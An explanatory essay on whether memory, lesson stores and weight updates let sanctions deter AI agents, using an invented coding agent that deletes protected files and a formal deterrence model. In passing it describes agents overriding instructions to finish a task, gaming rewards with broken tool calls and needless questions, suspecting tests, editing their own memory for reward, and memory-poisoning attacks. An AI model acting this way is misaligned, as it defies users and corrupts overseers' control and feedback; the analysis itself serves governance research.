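# Memory, continual learning and the deterrence of AI agents

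## What deterrence asks of an agent, and what an agent without memory lacks

Deterrence prevents an act by threatening a sanction, so that someone who might commit the act refrains because they expect to be punished. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham developed the classical version of the idea in the eighteenth century as a theory of criminal punishment, and criminologists have since studied it in people, who normally remember their punishments. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or send messages as well as produce text. In its simplest form, it starts each task with no record of the last one. Developers have begun to add several kinds of memory, which raises the question of whether a sanction today can change what an agent does weeks later, and whether that would count as deterrence.

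Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space but keep the original data files. The agent deletes the originals, which are the largest files in the folder. The user reprimands it and revokes its permission to delete anything. For the rest of the afternoon, the agent works carefully and asks before each change. The user then closes the session and opens a new one the next morning.

Something similar seems to have happened. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. While clearing out a test folder, the agent followed links that pointed back to the live files, deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes, and then reported the damage. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and it describes an accident, because the agent did not recognise the links as links. A penalty for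 deleting originals cannot deter an agent that thinks it is deleting copies. The agent in the invented case, by contrast, could see the instruction, could tell which files it covered, and deleted them anyway because that was the quickest way to finish.

### Three versions of the next morning

The afternoon's work was one episode, a single bounded run of an agent. When an episode ends, the agent's working context (the text available to the model) disappears unless something saves it. The reprimand and the lost permission are both sanctions, penalties that somebody imposes because of a violation. The careful behaviour that followed is within-episode adaptation, a change caused by feedback still in the context, without any change to the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training). Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a feature that produces this kind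 of adaptation. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who refuses an action can attach a comment, which the program passes to the model as the reason for the refusal while the work continues.

The agent takes action a with probability π_θ(a | c), where θ is its weights and c is its context. The reprimand added text to c. It can affect what the agent does the next morning only if some trace of it remains in θ or c.

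If nobody saved anything from the session, the reprimand is gone the next day, because Anthropic notes that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. The weights are the same as before the deletion, so if the user gives the same instruction over the same files, the agent is as likely to delete them as it was the day before. It may act differently because its output involves some randomness, but the reprimand has no effect on what it does.

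Now suppose the reprimand was saved. Claude Code can store it in instruction files that the user writes or in notes that the agent writes based on the user's corrections. The program loads both into the model's context at the start of every session. The model takes them into account, but nothing forces it to follow them. So c has changed, and the behaviour may change with it. The wording matters, because a note such as "Keep the original data files" only restates the rule. The agent has a basis for expecting another sanction only if the note records the first one, as in "Deleted the originals; the user revoked delete permission".

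In the remaining version, the developer trains the model on the incident, with a negative signal attached to the deletion. This is a training penalty, a signal that changes the weights directly whether or not the model anticipates it. The next morning's context contains no trace of the incident, but θ has changed and the agent may be less inclined to delete. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that this is different from punishment. A person who faces discipline knows beforehand that they may lose future authority for misconduct, and that knowledge affects their decision, whereas a model update arrives afterwards, as engineering feedback on an artefact. The contrast accurately describes a single correction, but it may not hold for a long course of training, which could in principle teach a model to anticipate sanctions and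 take them into account.

### Adjustment, avoidance and deterrence

In each version where something survives, the agent may leave the originals alone, but an observer who sees only that behavior cannot tell why. At least three levels of response could explain good conduct after a sanction.

The lowest level is adjustment to feedback the agent can currently see, which is enough to explain the careful afternoon. The next is remembered avoidance, in which the agent does not repeat an act because it has a record of the act going badly, without weighing any future sanction. A cook who stops buying from a shop because its fish was once off is doing this, and nobody would call the cook deterred. Deterrence requires the agent to refrain from an act because it expects a sanction. A training penalty does not inherently belong to any one of these levels, because it may leave only a disinclination to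 delete in the weights, or something more elaborate.

Words like "expects" and "weighs" can seem to treat software as a person. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on how to identify AI agents and assign liability for them, responds to the same objection to its talk of incentives. Its argument requires only that an agent be goal-oriented, behaving in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and does not require that it feel fear or satisfaction. Similarly, saying here that an agent expects a sanction means that its choices vary with information about how likely and how severe the sanction is, which experiments can check.

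### Three tests

If an agent refrains because it expects a sanction, its restraint should begin when the expectation begins, cover the same situations, and end when the expectation ends. These three tests follow from the definition of deterrence, but they are not an established standard in criminology or AI research.

One test of deterrence is whether an agent's behaviour changes when someone announces a sanction it has never experienced. Remembered avoidance cannot produce this change, because the agent has no bad episode to remember. An announcement also repeats and emphasises the rule, so the right control is an agent that receives the rule with equal emphasis but no sanction. An agent without any memory can pass this test. For example, it can read in its instructions that the system logs every deletion and that an agent which removes originals loses its tools for a week, and immediately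 form an expectation from that information.

One test of deterrence is whether the agent's change in behavior extends to other acts that break the same rule. The user's rule was to keep the originals, and an agent can also break it by overwriting them, emptying them, or moving them to a folder that the system wipes every night. An agent that stops deleting and starts overwriting has learned only to avoid one command. Failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it, because an agent that has a well-worded note, or whose model is good at inferring the purpose of an instruction, will avoid overwriting without considering penalties.

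One test of deterrence is whether the restraint lapses when someone credibly withdraws the sanction but leaves the rule in force. A deterred agent should go back to deleting originals wherever that helps with the task. An agent acting on a record has no reason to, since the record is still there. Neither does an agent that keeps the files simply because the user asked, so most users would prefer an agent that fails this test. Withdrawal is also the hardest of the three conditions to stage, because the agent may take it as a hint that nobody cares about the rule any more, or may suspect a trap. In one set of runs described in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of AI incidents (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), the reasoning of Google's Gemini model mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of 20 runs.

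A sanction can be highly effective and still fall short on these tests. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues on pricing agents that learn by Q-learning, a method in which the program estimates the long-run payoff of each action and revises the estimate after every round. Left alone, the agents reliably learned to keep prices high together without communicating. The experimenters then added to the learning rule a penalty for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as they raised the penalty, and approached zero when it was large. The running estimate is arguably a kind of expectation, but learners of this type read no text, so an announcement would not reach them. If the experimenters lifted the penalty, the agents would go on avoiding high prices until further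 rounds had revised the estimates. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to govern agents by publishing rules and penalties in advance, though perhaps not for someone who only wants fair prices.

There is little evidence of full deterrence outside the laboratory. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents that AI companies and evaluators disclosed in 2026, and found nothing that corresponds to classical deterrence, which requires the actor to anticipate a sanction. This finding deserves less weight, though, because incident records include only cases in which agents broke the rules. An agent that considered an intrusion, expected a penalty and held back would not appear in them.

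### What a deterrable agent needs

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a defence policy paper, treats deterrence as dependent on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. For a rule to deter an agent, this means the agent must know the rule, estimate the risk of a sanction, have a stake in later episodes and be able to choose otherwise.

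An agent without memory can still know the rule, because the operator can easily put it into the context of every session. Whether the agent can choose otherwise depends partly on how people set the task. If deleting the originals is the only way to free enough space, the agent needs some acceptable way to stop and report failure. Lemieux and Abouzeid emphasize such "sanctioned exits" after finding that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, misconfigured instructions left some agents with no solution within the permitted scope.

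An agent has a stake if something that could happen in later episodes would count as a loss given its goals. DeBardeleben doubts that current systems have a stake, and points out that foresight does not provide one. An agent may accurately predict that a shortcut will hide a fault in a simulation, and still take it because the deployment rewards finishing the job. Memory does not obviously provide a stake either, since an agent could have a perfect record of losing its delete permission and be indifferent to losing it again.

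Memory matters most for perceived sanction risk, the agent's own estimate of the probability that it will be caught and punished. Announcements can set an initial estimate, and experience corrects it by showing whether anyone checks the logs and whether the threatened penalty is ever imposed. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) reviews what psychologists know about episodic memory, the memory of particular events in which one took part. People use it to think about the future as well as to recall the past. In one psychological model, they estimate the value of possible actions by sampling similar past episodes, and patients with damage to brain regions involved in memory do unusually badly when asked to imagine future scenes. An agent without episodic memory can still reason from its instructions and from any general information about enforcement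 in its training data, but it cannot learn from past interactions whether a particular user checks the logs.

The record of an agent's violations can be kept outside the agent. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents a model of this, based on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on institutions. In the model, the institution counts violations and raises the penalty with each repetition, which turns a game that rewarded cheating into one that rewards cooperation. According to the paper, forward-looking agents can be expected to anticipate the rising penalty and avoid violations. They can do so only if they know the count and the rising penalty before they choose. An agent that begins every session afresh must be given this information each time.

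### Sanctions on an agent that keeps nothing

The user in the example can still sanction a stateless agent, one that retains nothing between episodes, with some effect. Withdrawing a permission works the next morning, even if no other sanction does. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces permission rules. If the user has barred a whole tool, the program removes it from the model's context, so the agent never sees it. This is incapacitation, which prevents violations by removing or restricting the violator, whatever it has learned. In the notation above, the restriction changes which actions a are available and can leave θ and the agent's record of the past unchanged. Deterrence instead leaves the act possible but makes it unattractive, so it needs an agent that can choose.

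Incapacitation works only as well as the barrier that enforces it. A Claude Code rule that blocks the delete command does not block the same program when the agent calls it by its file path, and Anthropic warns users not to treat such rules as a security boundary. The barrier must also apply to the right agent. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it at almost no cost, and a restriction tied to the old version does not carry over to the new one. Incapacitating a stateless agent therefore requires someone else to keep a record of its offence and identity.

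*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) builds these points into a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a shared knowledge base. Penalties rise from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. An agent sanctioned in one round may be unaware of it in the next, so the system enforces the restrictions itself and lets agents and operators look up each agent's sanction status. Johnson expects these penalties to deter agents that retain state and attentive operators, and only to contain the rest.

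Operators matter because, unlike an agent without memory, they usually remember past sanctions. At the higher steps of Johnson's ladder, the system notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair the fault. A ban that means nothing to the agent then serves as a warning to someone with a business or reputation to lose. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article on whether criminal law should reach AI systems directly, accepts that punishing an AI could have some general deterrent effect but prefers measures aimed at people. How well a ladder like Johnson's would work on agents or operators is unknown, because the graduated sanctions were never triggered in his simulation of 100 agents.

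## How a past sanction can be stored and brought back

An agent without memory relies on its operator or the surrounding software to remember past sanctions. An agent with memory could do some of this itself. Suppose the agent that deleted the original data files faces a similar choice three weeks later. For the user's reprimand to affect that choice, something must notice the reprimand, connect it to the deletion, write it down, keep the record, retrieve it at the right moment and give it weight against the goal of finishing the task. Each of these six steps depends on the ones before it. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the reprimand would affect the later choice in about 53% of cases.

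### The update rule

Agents that learn from experience differ mainly in which of their parts they change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe them all with one rule. With A for the agent as a whole, so that θ can go on standing for the weights alone, the rule is:

A′ = f(A, τ, r), where A = (θ, m, T, W)

A holds everything that can change: the weights θ, the memory m, the tools T and the workflow W, which is the order in which the system calls its parts. The trajectory τ is the episode's sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), who use the same rule in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, write that the feedback r can be a numerical reward, a written criticism or simply the outcome. The function f turns A, τ and r into the updated agent A′. It might be a training step, a prompt for a language model to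 write down lessons, or a line of code that appends text to a file.

A sanction can enter the rule through τ if the agent saw it happen, or through r if someone reported it afterwards. Revoking the delete permission changes T and works without any learning. The reprimand can affect later episodes only if f carries it into m or θ.

### Where a sanction can get lost

Most systems that learn from their own runs look for failed tasks, but an agent can commit a violation while completing its task. The agent that deleted the originals, for example, did free up the disk space. In *ReasoningBank*, a memory system by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), a language model reads each finished run and labels it a success or a failure. On a set of shopping-website tasks, its labels were right 72.7% of the time. The system performed about equally well when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies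 between 70% and 90%. This tolerance for labelling errors is reassuring for an agent that learns shopping strategies over many runs, but less so for a sanction that may occur only once. People are unreliable reporters too. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) adapt a safety filter using users' complaints, and they assume that users report only some mistakes, blame the wrong thing, or present a personal preference as a safety concern.

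An agent that notices a sanction must still connect it to the right act, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. If a user revokes a permission after a session of forty actions, the agent could conclude that it should avoid large files, a particular folder, or acting without asking. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) warns that if an agent's reflection misses the real cause, it may keep reinforcing the same poor path.

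Some designs try to limit this. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) has a separate curator agent write the records. The curator sees the files from the finished attempt but not the failed agent's own account of how close it came. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model not to write a failure lesson just because an appropriate action got an unhelpful response. That could keep an undeserved sanction from becoming a lesson, but it also leaves the model to decide which sanctions were deserved. The same prompt bars the model from using scores or checker results that the agent could not see, so a penalty recorded only in the operator's log would never become a lesson.

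Writing a lesson down usually means shortening it. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent fails a coding problem three times, retrieves the three episodes and condenses them into a general rule to check for empty inputs. The rule no longer refers to the episodes, which matters little for a coding error, but the same procedure applied to a sanction could keep "ask before deleting originals" and drop the fact that a permission was revoked. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a report on a lesson memory that IBM uses in its products, found that compressing the lessons into a checklist discarded most of their value, because the value lay in one-off lessons about particular situations. It also describes a simpler failure, in which the software that should have triggered the writing of memories never ran.

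Once stored, the record of a sanction has to last. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the system that started much of this work, usually kept one to three reflections so they would fit in the model's context. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) also keeps at most three and drops the oldest first, so three further failures of any kind would push a sanction out.

*DAEDALUS* (2026) prunes differently. After each attempt at a task, a model rewrites the list of lessons and drops any that the attempt proved wrong. Suppose the list warns that the agent will lose its delete permission if it deletes originals, and the agent deletes one without anyone noticing. The attempt then looks like evidence against the warning, so the model may remove the warning. One unnoticed deletion should lower the agent's estimate of the risk, but it doesn't prove the warning wrong.

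Retrieval usually works by similarity. The system turns each stored entry and the new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and fetches the entries nearest the task. Closeness mostly reflects topic, so a harmless question about the data files could bring back the reprimand, while a request to shrink a photo archive might not, even though overwriting the original photos would break the same rule. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that neither a close match in meaning nor a record of past success guarantees that a memory will help with the current task.

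*DeepEdu-F* (2026) shows that an agent can write down lessons from its mistakes and still often make similar ones. In 500 tasks, the agent failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures (81%) closely resembled at least one later failure. Seventeen resembled at least twenty later failures. The 81% probably overstates true repetition, because the measure compares descriptions of the errors, and those descriptions may all be similar within one dataset. The measure also doesn't separate lessons the agent never retrieved from lessons it retrieved but didn't follow.

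Finally, the retrieved entry has to count for something. In most systems it is simply more text in the context, alongside an instruction to finish the task. LiSA is more careful about when a stored rule may influence a decision. If users' reports have confirmed a broad rule s times and contradicted it d times, Kim and colleagues compute

confidence = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + d)

The formula gives a cautious estimate of how often the rule will be right, and the system uses the rule only if the estimate clears a threshold. With δ set at 0.1 for illustration, a rule with one confirmation and no contradictions scores 0.32, and a rule with ten confirmations scores 0.81. This prevents one complaint from changing a filter too much. It would also keep the system from using a lesson from a single severe sanction, because the formula counts reports without weighing how serious they were.

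### Raw history

The simplest way to store a past sanction is to keep it in the transcript. At step t, the context contains the instructions and everything since, (s₀, a₀, …, s_t), so a reprimand at any step is available at every later one. The agent can read the user's exact words, the act that led to them and any threat about what will happen next time, with no need for a summary or a search.

Context length limits how long a sanction can be kept in an agent's context. When Composer 1.5, a coding model made by the software company Cursor, runs short of context, it summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. On hard tasks it may summarise its own summaries, as Digital Magazin's *Cursor Composer 1.5* explains. Cursor says that accuracy holds up, but accuracy on coding tasks does not measure whether a reprimand is retained through repeated summarising.

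Some people expect the context limit to matter less and less. Dwarkesh's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their argument that if six months of work could fit into the context, an agent could learn a job without any change to its weights. DeChant is doubtful, since the model would have to reprocess the whole history at every step, current models do worse on very long inputs, and agents may eventually run for decades. A sanction from last spring might still be in such a context, but the agent would have to find it among millions of words and give it enough weight in its decisions.

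### Stores of distilled lessons

Reflexion uses a language model in three roles. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory and the score and writes down what the Actor should have done. That text goes into the context for the next attempt. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts, and Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 22 percentage points over strong baselines. In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia articles, an agent that got both the transcript of its last attempt and a written reflection scored 8 points higher than one that got only the transcript.

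Reflexion's agent retries the same task, so the lesson always fits and the agent doesn't need to search for it. Ouyang and colleagues built ReasoningBank for a stream of different tasks. Each entry in its store has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. For each new task, the system fetches the closest entries and adds them to the model's instructions. When the task ends, the system extracts strategies if the judge labelled the run a success, or pitfalls if the judge labelled it a failure, and adds them to the store. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

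Learning from failures as well as successes raised ReasoningBank's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. When failures were added to two rival systems designed to store only successful runs, Synapse rose by about one point and AWM fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. An agent may treat a stored bad run as an example to follow unless something marks it as a warning, so an unmarked record of a violation could lead the agent to repeat it.

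More recent work gives qualified support to learning from failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that failed runs add guidance beyond what successful runs provide, but that the lessons depend on how the agent interprets the failure. The agent's memory links each insight to its supporting evidence, which the agent can revisit when an attempt stalls or an insight looks doubtful. Such links would suit sanctions well, because a short rule could point to the episode in which the user revoked the permission. However, all of these experiments concern failed tasks. They show that agents can use text to carry a lesson from one episode to another, but not whether an agent would treat a recorded penalty as a reason to expect another.

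### Weight updates

An online weight update changes θ using experience from after deployment. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update is

θ′ = θ + η · r · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | c)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in context c. If a is the deletion and r is negative, the weights move in the opposite direction, which makes deletion less likely in c. Because all contexts share the same weights, deletion probably becomes less likely in similar contexts too.

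Nothing in this formula represents a threat. The developer chooses r after the act, and the update makes the act less likely without adding any information about who is checking or what happens next time. This is why a weight update may be only a training penalty applied later. To get something closer to deterrence, a developer would have to vary the threat. In some training runs, the context would include an announced sanction for deleting originals, and the penalty would follow. In others, there would be neither. The easiest way for the model to do well would then be to make its behaviour depend on the announcement. Ordinary user feedback does not pair announcements with penalties in this way.

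Cursor's later model, Composer 2.5, shows how a written lesson can become a change in the weights. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), when the model made a mistake in training, such as calling an unavailable tool, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools. It then trained the model to behave without the hint as it had with it. For a hint h, context c and action a, training moves π_θ(a | c) towards π_θ(a | c, h). If the hint said that the user revoked delete permission last time, the trained model would leave the originals alone even with no warning in its context. Withdrawing the threat later would make no difference, because the behaviour would no longer depend on it.

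Weight updates survive the end of every session, but new training can overwrite what a model learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the usual remedies into replaying old data during new training, limiting how far important weights can move, and adding new capacity for new skills. If a sanction produced a handful of training examples, their effect would need some protection of this kind to last through many later updates.

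### How the carriers compare

| | History in context | Store of lessons | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Next action | Usually the next episode | Hours at best, often months |
| Durability | Until the episode ends or a summary drops it | Until a person or program removes it | Until later training overwrites it |
| Legibility | Complete but long | Short and readable | Not readable from the weights |
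| Correction | Add a message | Edit or delete the entry | Retrain, or restore an older version |
| Tied to an expected sanction | Yes, if the threat is in the text | Only if the entry records the sanction | Usually not |

Sanctions are sometimes mistaken, so it matters how easily they can be corrected. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which describes a memory for robots, points out that an operator can open an explicit memory and correct an overly broad rule, but that this is hard once experience has gone into the weights. Lin and colleagues add that nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. A developer can restore an earlier copy of the whole model, but loses everything the model has learned since.

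If people can easily correct a record, the agent may be able to change it too. DeChant therefore proposes that users, but not agents, should be able to add and delete memories. He worries that an agent whose reward depends on the contents of its memory could get more reward by altering the memory than by behaving well. An agent that could delete the record of its own sanction would raise the same problem.

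The store of lessons looks like the most promising way to carry deterrence from one episode to the next, provided that the entry records what the sanction was, who imposed it and whether it still applies. A weight update would be more useful to someone who wants the deletions to stop whether or not a threat is in force.

### Shared stores

Several agents can read the same store. In *Negative Knowledge*, the curator's records go into a shared bank that a research agent reads before it proposes its next experiment. DeChant suggests that users could warn an agent by adding records of undesirable episodes it never went through. Either arrangement would let the record of one agent's sanction reach many copies.

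Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, which works on the person who was punished, from general deterrence, which works on others who hear about the punishment. For copies of one model, the distinction almost disappears. The agent that lost its delete permission starts the next session with a fresh context and can learn about the sanction only from the store. A copy with the same weights that reads the same entry is in the same position. The wording of the entry could still separate them, because "This user revoked delete permission from the agent in session 12" gives a copy less reason to expect a sanction than "this user revokes delete permission from any agent that removes originals".

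A shared store also spreads errors. If the curator blames the wrong act, every agent that reads the store inherits the mistake, and an attacker who can write to the store could add records of sanctions that never happened. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework that updates itself from experience. All 40 persisted, and the built-in security scanner blocked only one attack on that route. DeChant suggests that sharing memories could make agents' behaviour more predictable, but that some agents may need to keep some memories private so that potentially dangerous information does not spread.

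### How selecting for success loses safety lessons

Designers generally choose f to maximize the total of u(τ, r) over many tasks, where u measures how well the agent performed. This tends to preserve memories that raise task success. Lessons from sanctions often lower task success, at least as the system measures it. An agent that asks before deleting takes an extra step, and one that stops because it has no permitted way to free enough space fails the task.

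Systems that store only successful runs, as Synapse and AWM did in their original form, cannot store such a lesson. A system that also learns from failures may still miss it, because its judge checks whether the agent completed the task. In the disk-space case, the judge could well mark the run as a success, and the store would then gain an entry advising the agent to repeat the violation by deleting the largest files first. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory associates refunds with good ratings, and which starts offering refunds that nobody requested. One way to avoid this would be to keep sanctions in a separate part of the store with its own deletion rules, so that they are kept even if they do not improve the success rate.

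### What products do in late 2026

Several agent products now keep memory between sessions. Claude Code has instruction files and notes, and *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* mentions that Anthropic also offers "dreaming", which consolidates the memory of the agents it hosts. IBM's system, which runs in its CUGA agent and its watsonx Orchestrate platform, extracts one to three short instructions from each episode and merges them into guidelines, each with a count of the lessons that support it. The right amount of memory depended on the model. These products are built to make agents better at their tasks, and a sanction gets into memory only if a user's correction or the agent's own notes happen to mention it.

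Weight updates from live use are much less common. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights, and Dwarkesh complains that AI labs are throwing away their most valuable data. In January 2026 Datawizz, which sells tools for specialised models, announced a service that it says turns users' edits and reopened support tickets into training data, with tests before each release. Customers decide how often to retrain.

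Models that edit their own weights are still a research subject. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that one model did this and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

Cursor has gone furthest in updating weights from live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. When Cursor described the process, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

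Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, and released a new version as often as every five hours, according to a summary by daily.dev. In a live comparison reported by Daily Dose of Data Science, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These effects are small, and the figures are the company's own.

When a user rejects an edit by Cursor's Composer model, the rejection adds a tiny negative signal to the training of the version that everyone will be using a few hours later. This is an almost pure training penalty, since the version that made the edit was not warned of the penalty and the version that replaces it has no record of the episode. Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor found the problem through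 monitoring and changed the reward function.

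## Theory: when a remembered sanction changes a choice

Suppose that three weeks after the deletion, the coding agent has its delete permission back, the disk is full again, and a note about the earlier sanction is in the agent's context. The note deters the agent if it makes the agent expect to lose more than it gains by deleting the originals. Economists who study crime treat offenders as people who make this comparison, and the same calculation shows which parts of the comparison a memory can change.

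### The deterrence condition

An agent refrains from a violation if

g < p × dᵏ × s

Here g is what the agent gains by breaking the rule, compared with the best it could do while keeping it, s is what the agent loses from the sanction, and p is the agent's perceived sanction risk. The sanction arrives k episodes after the act, and d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each episode relative to the one before. Both g and s are in the same units, which depend on what the agent's goals treat as gain and loss.

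A remembered sanction can change p, but it cannot by itself make the sanction matter to the agent or raise d.

An agent that cares only about the present episode has d = 0. A sanction in a later episode, such as a ban that starts tomorrow, then has no weight, however certain or severe it is and however well the agent remembers past sanctions. The agent can still respond to a sanction that lands before the episode ends, such as a program cutting it off halfway through its task, because k is then 0 and the sanction is not discounted.

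### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, as an illustration. Deleting the originals is worth 10 to the agent, the sanction would cost it 100, and it cares about later episodes as much as the present one (d = 1). Before it has any experience, it estimates the risk as if it had seen ten violations and one sanction. Each violation in its records then adds one to the total, and each sanction adds one to the count of sanctions:

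p = (1 + sanctions on record) / (10 + violations on record)

| What the agent has to go on | p | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its starting estimate | 1/10 | 10.0 | Indifferent |
| One remembered sanction | 2/11 | 18.2 | Refrains |
| The same, plus ten unpunished violations by other copies | 2/21 | 9.5 | Violates |
| One remembered sanction, with d = 0.7 and a delay of two episodes | 2/11 | 8.9 | Violates |

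One sanction is enough to deter this agent. Nine reports of copies escaping sanction would bring it back to indifference, and ten would undo the deterrence. Because the gain from a violation is a tenth of the sanction, one sanction still offsets nine escapes if the agent starts with a firmer estimate, say 10 sanctions in 100 violations. However, a firmer estimate keeps the agent closer to indifference throughout.

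A delayed sanction can fail to deter an agent even if the agent's estimate of the risk stays the same. With d = 0.7, a sanction that comes one episode after the act carries an expected loss of 12.7, and the agent refrains. If the sanction comes two episodes after the act, the expected loss falls to 8.9, and the operator would have to raise the sanction above 112 to deter the agent.

The example assumes that the agent gives other copies' experience the same weight as its own. It might have reason to give it less, for instance if the copies worked for users who never check their logs. If it gave their records half weight, the ten escapes would count as five, the expected penalty would be 12.5, and the agent would still refrain. Criminologists have tested similar updating models on people and found that they do not always update as the models predict.

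Over many episodes, an accurate memory moves p towards the operator's actual sanction rate. If that rate is 5%, a long memory makes the agent bolder than a stateless agent, whose estimate stays at the initial 10%. An operator who often threatens sanctions but rarely imposes them is therefore better off with a stateless agent. Memory strengthens deterrence only when the operator imposes sanctions more often than the agent initially assumed.

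Agents also correct underestimates of the risk faster than overestimates. An agent that underestimates the risk keeps violating the rule and soon learns that the risk is higher. One that overestimates it stops violating, so it records no new outcomes and can go on overestimating the risk indefinitely. That error protects the operator by keeping the agent compliant. A memory store shared between copies removes this protection, because other copies may keep testing the rule and recording what happens.

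### Stores that keep only successes

The updating rule works only if sanctioned and unsanctioned violations are equally likely to enter the store. A store that saves only successful runs breaks this condition because it tends to keep unsanctioned violations.

If copies of the agent commit 20 violations and the operator sanctions 4 of them, a complete record gives p = 5/30 and an expected cost of 16.7, so the agent refrains. A store that drops the 4 sanctioned runs holds 16 clean ones. Every entry in it is true, but it gives p = 1/26 and an expected cost of 3.8, so the agent badly underestimates the risk. The error grows with experience. After 200 violations and 40 sanctions, the expected cost is 19.5 with the complete record and 0.6 with the filtered one.

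Keeping only failures produces the opposite error. The four sanctioned runs alone give p = 5/14 and an expected cost of 35.7, about twice what the full record supports. This overestimate can be a problem even for an operator who wants the rule kept. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions can over-deter, leaving agents so conservative that they also avoid legitimate cooperation.

An agent that knew how its store filtered runs could correct for the filtering by treating the sixteen clean records as no evidence about sanctions and keeping its estimate at 1/10. A simpler remedy is for the software to keep running totals of violations and sanctions, even when it discards the episodes.

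### Whether a sanction can cost an agent anything

The example assumed that the agent would lose 100 if sanctioned. Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI agent can lose anything from a sanction, and their answers seem to depend on what kind of agent they have in mind.

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) consider a trading agent whose owner tells it to maximise profit and leaves it to learn how. It may learn that manipulating the market pays better than honest trading. One method is spoofing, which means moving the price by placing orders one intends to cancel. After spoofing helped set off the 2010 "flash crash" in US markets, the authorities traced the trading program to a man in Britain who had chosen the strategy himself. When an agent teaches itself to spoof, there may be no person who chose the strategy. The owner neither intended the crime nor could reasonably have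 foreseen it, and the agent lacks the moral capacities it would need to be blameworthy.

Nerantzi and Sartor propose to set blame aside and use the economists' theory of crime to ask how the law could deter the agent. Critics of that theory object that real people are often irrational, and that the state must not use people as a means of deterring others. Nerantzi and Sartor answer that neither objection applies to a machine that has no moral rights and is designed as a rational optimiser. They call such a machine a *machina economica* and argue that the law can deter it even though no one can meaningfully blame it.

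For a profit-maximising trader this seems right. A fine directly reduces the profit that the agent maximises, so s is the size of the fine. The argument carries over less easily to the coding agent, a language model without a written utility function. Only experiments can show whether losing a permission affects its choices as a fine would affect the trader's.

A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law would build the deterrent into the agent. Developers would add a compliance mechanism, such as an "AI deterrence formula", and the law would punish only people who failed to include one. The developer could supply the size of the sanction and the risk of incurring it, so the agent would need no memory of past sanctions.

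Kolt (2025) is more sceptical in *Governing AI Agents*. People control those they delegate work to by designing incentives, monitoring what they do and enforcing the terms. Kolt argues that these methods might not work on AI agents, which make decisions that nobody can interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. Each of these features weakens the right-hand side of the condition. An operator who cannot interpret an agent's decisions does not know what it would count as a loss. Scale lowers p, because reviewers see a smaller share of what agents do. Speed raises k, if agents discount by episode instead of by the calendar. Even with d = 0.999, a sanction keeps less than 1% of its weight if the agent gets through 5,000 episodes before anyone reads the logs.

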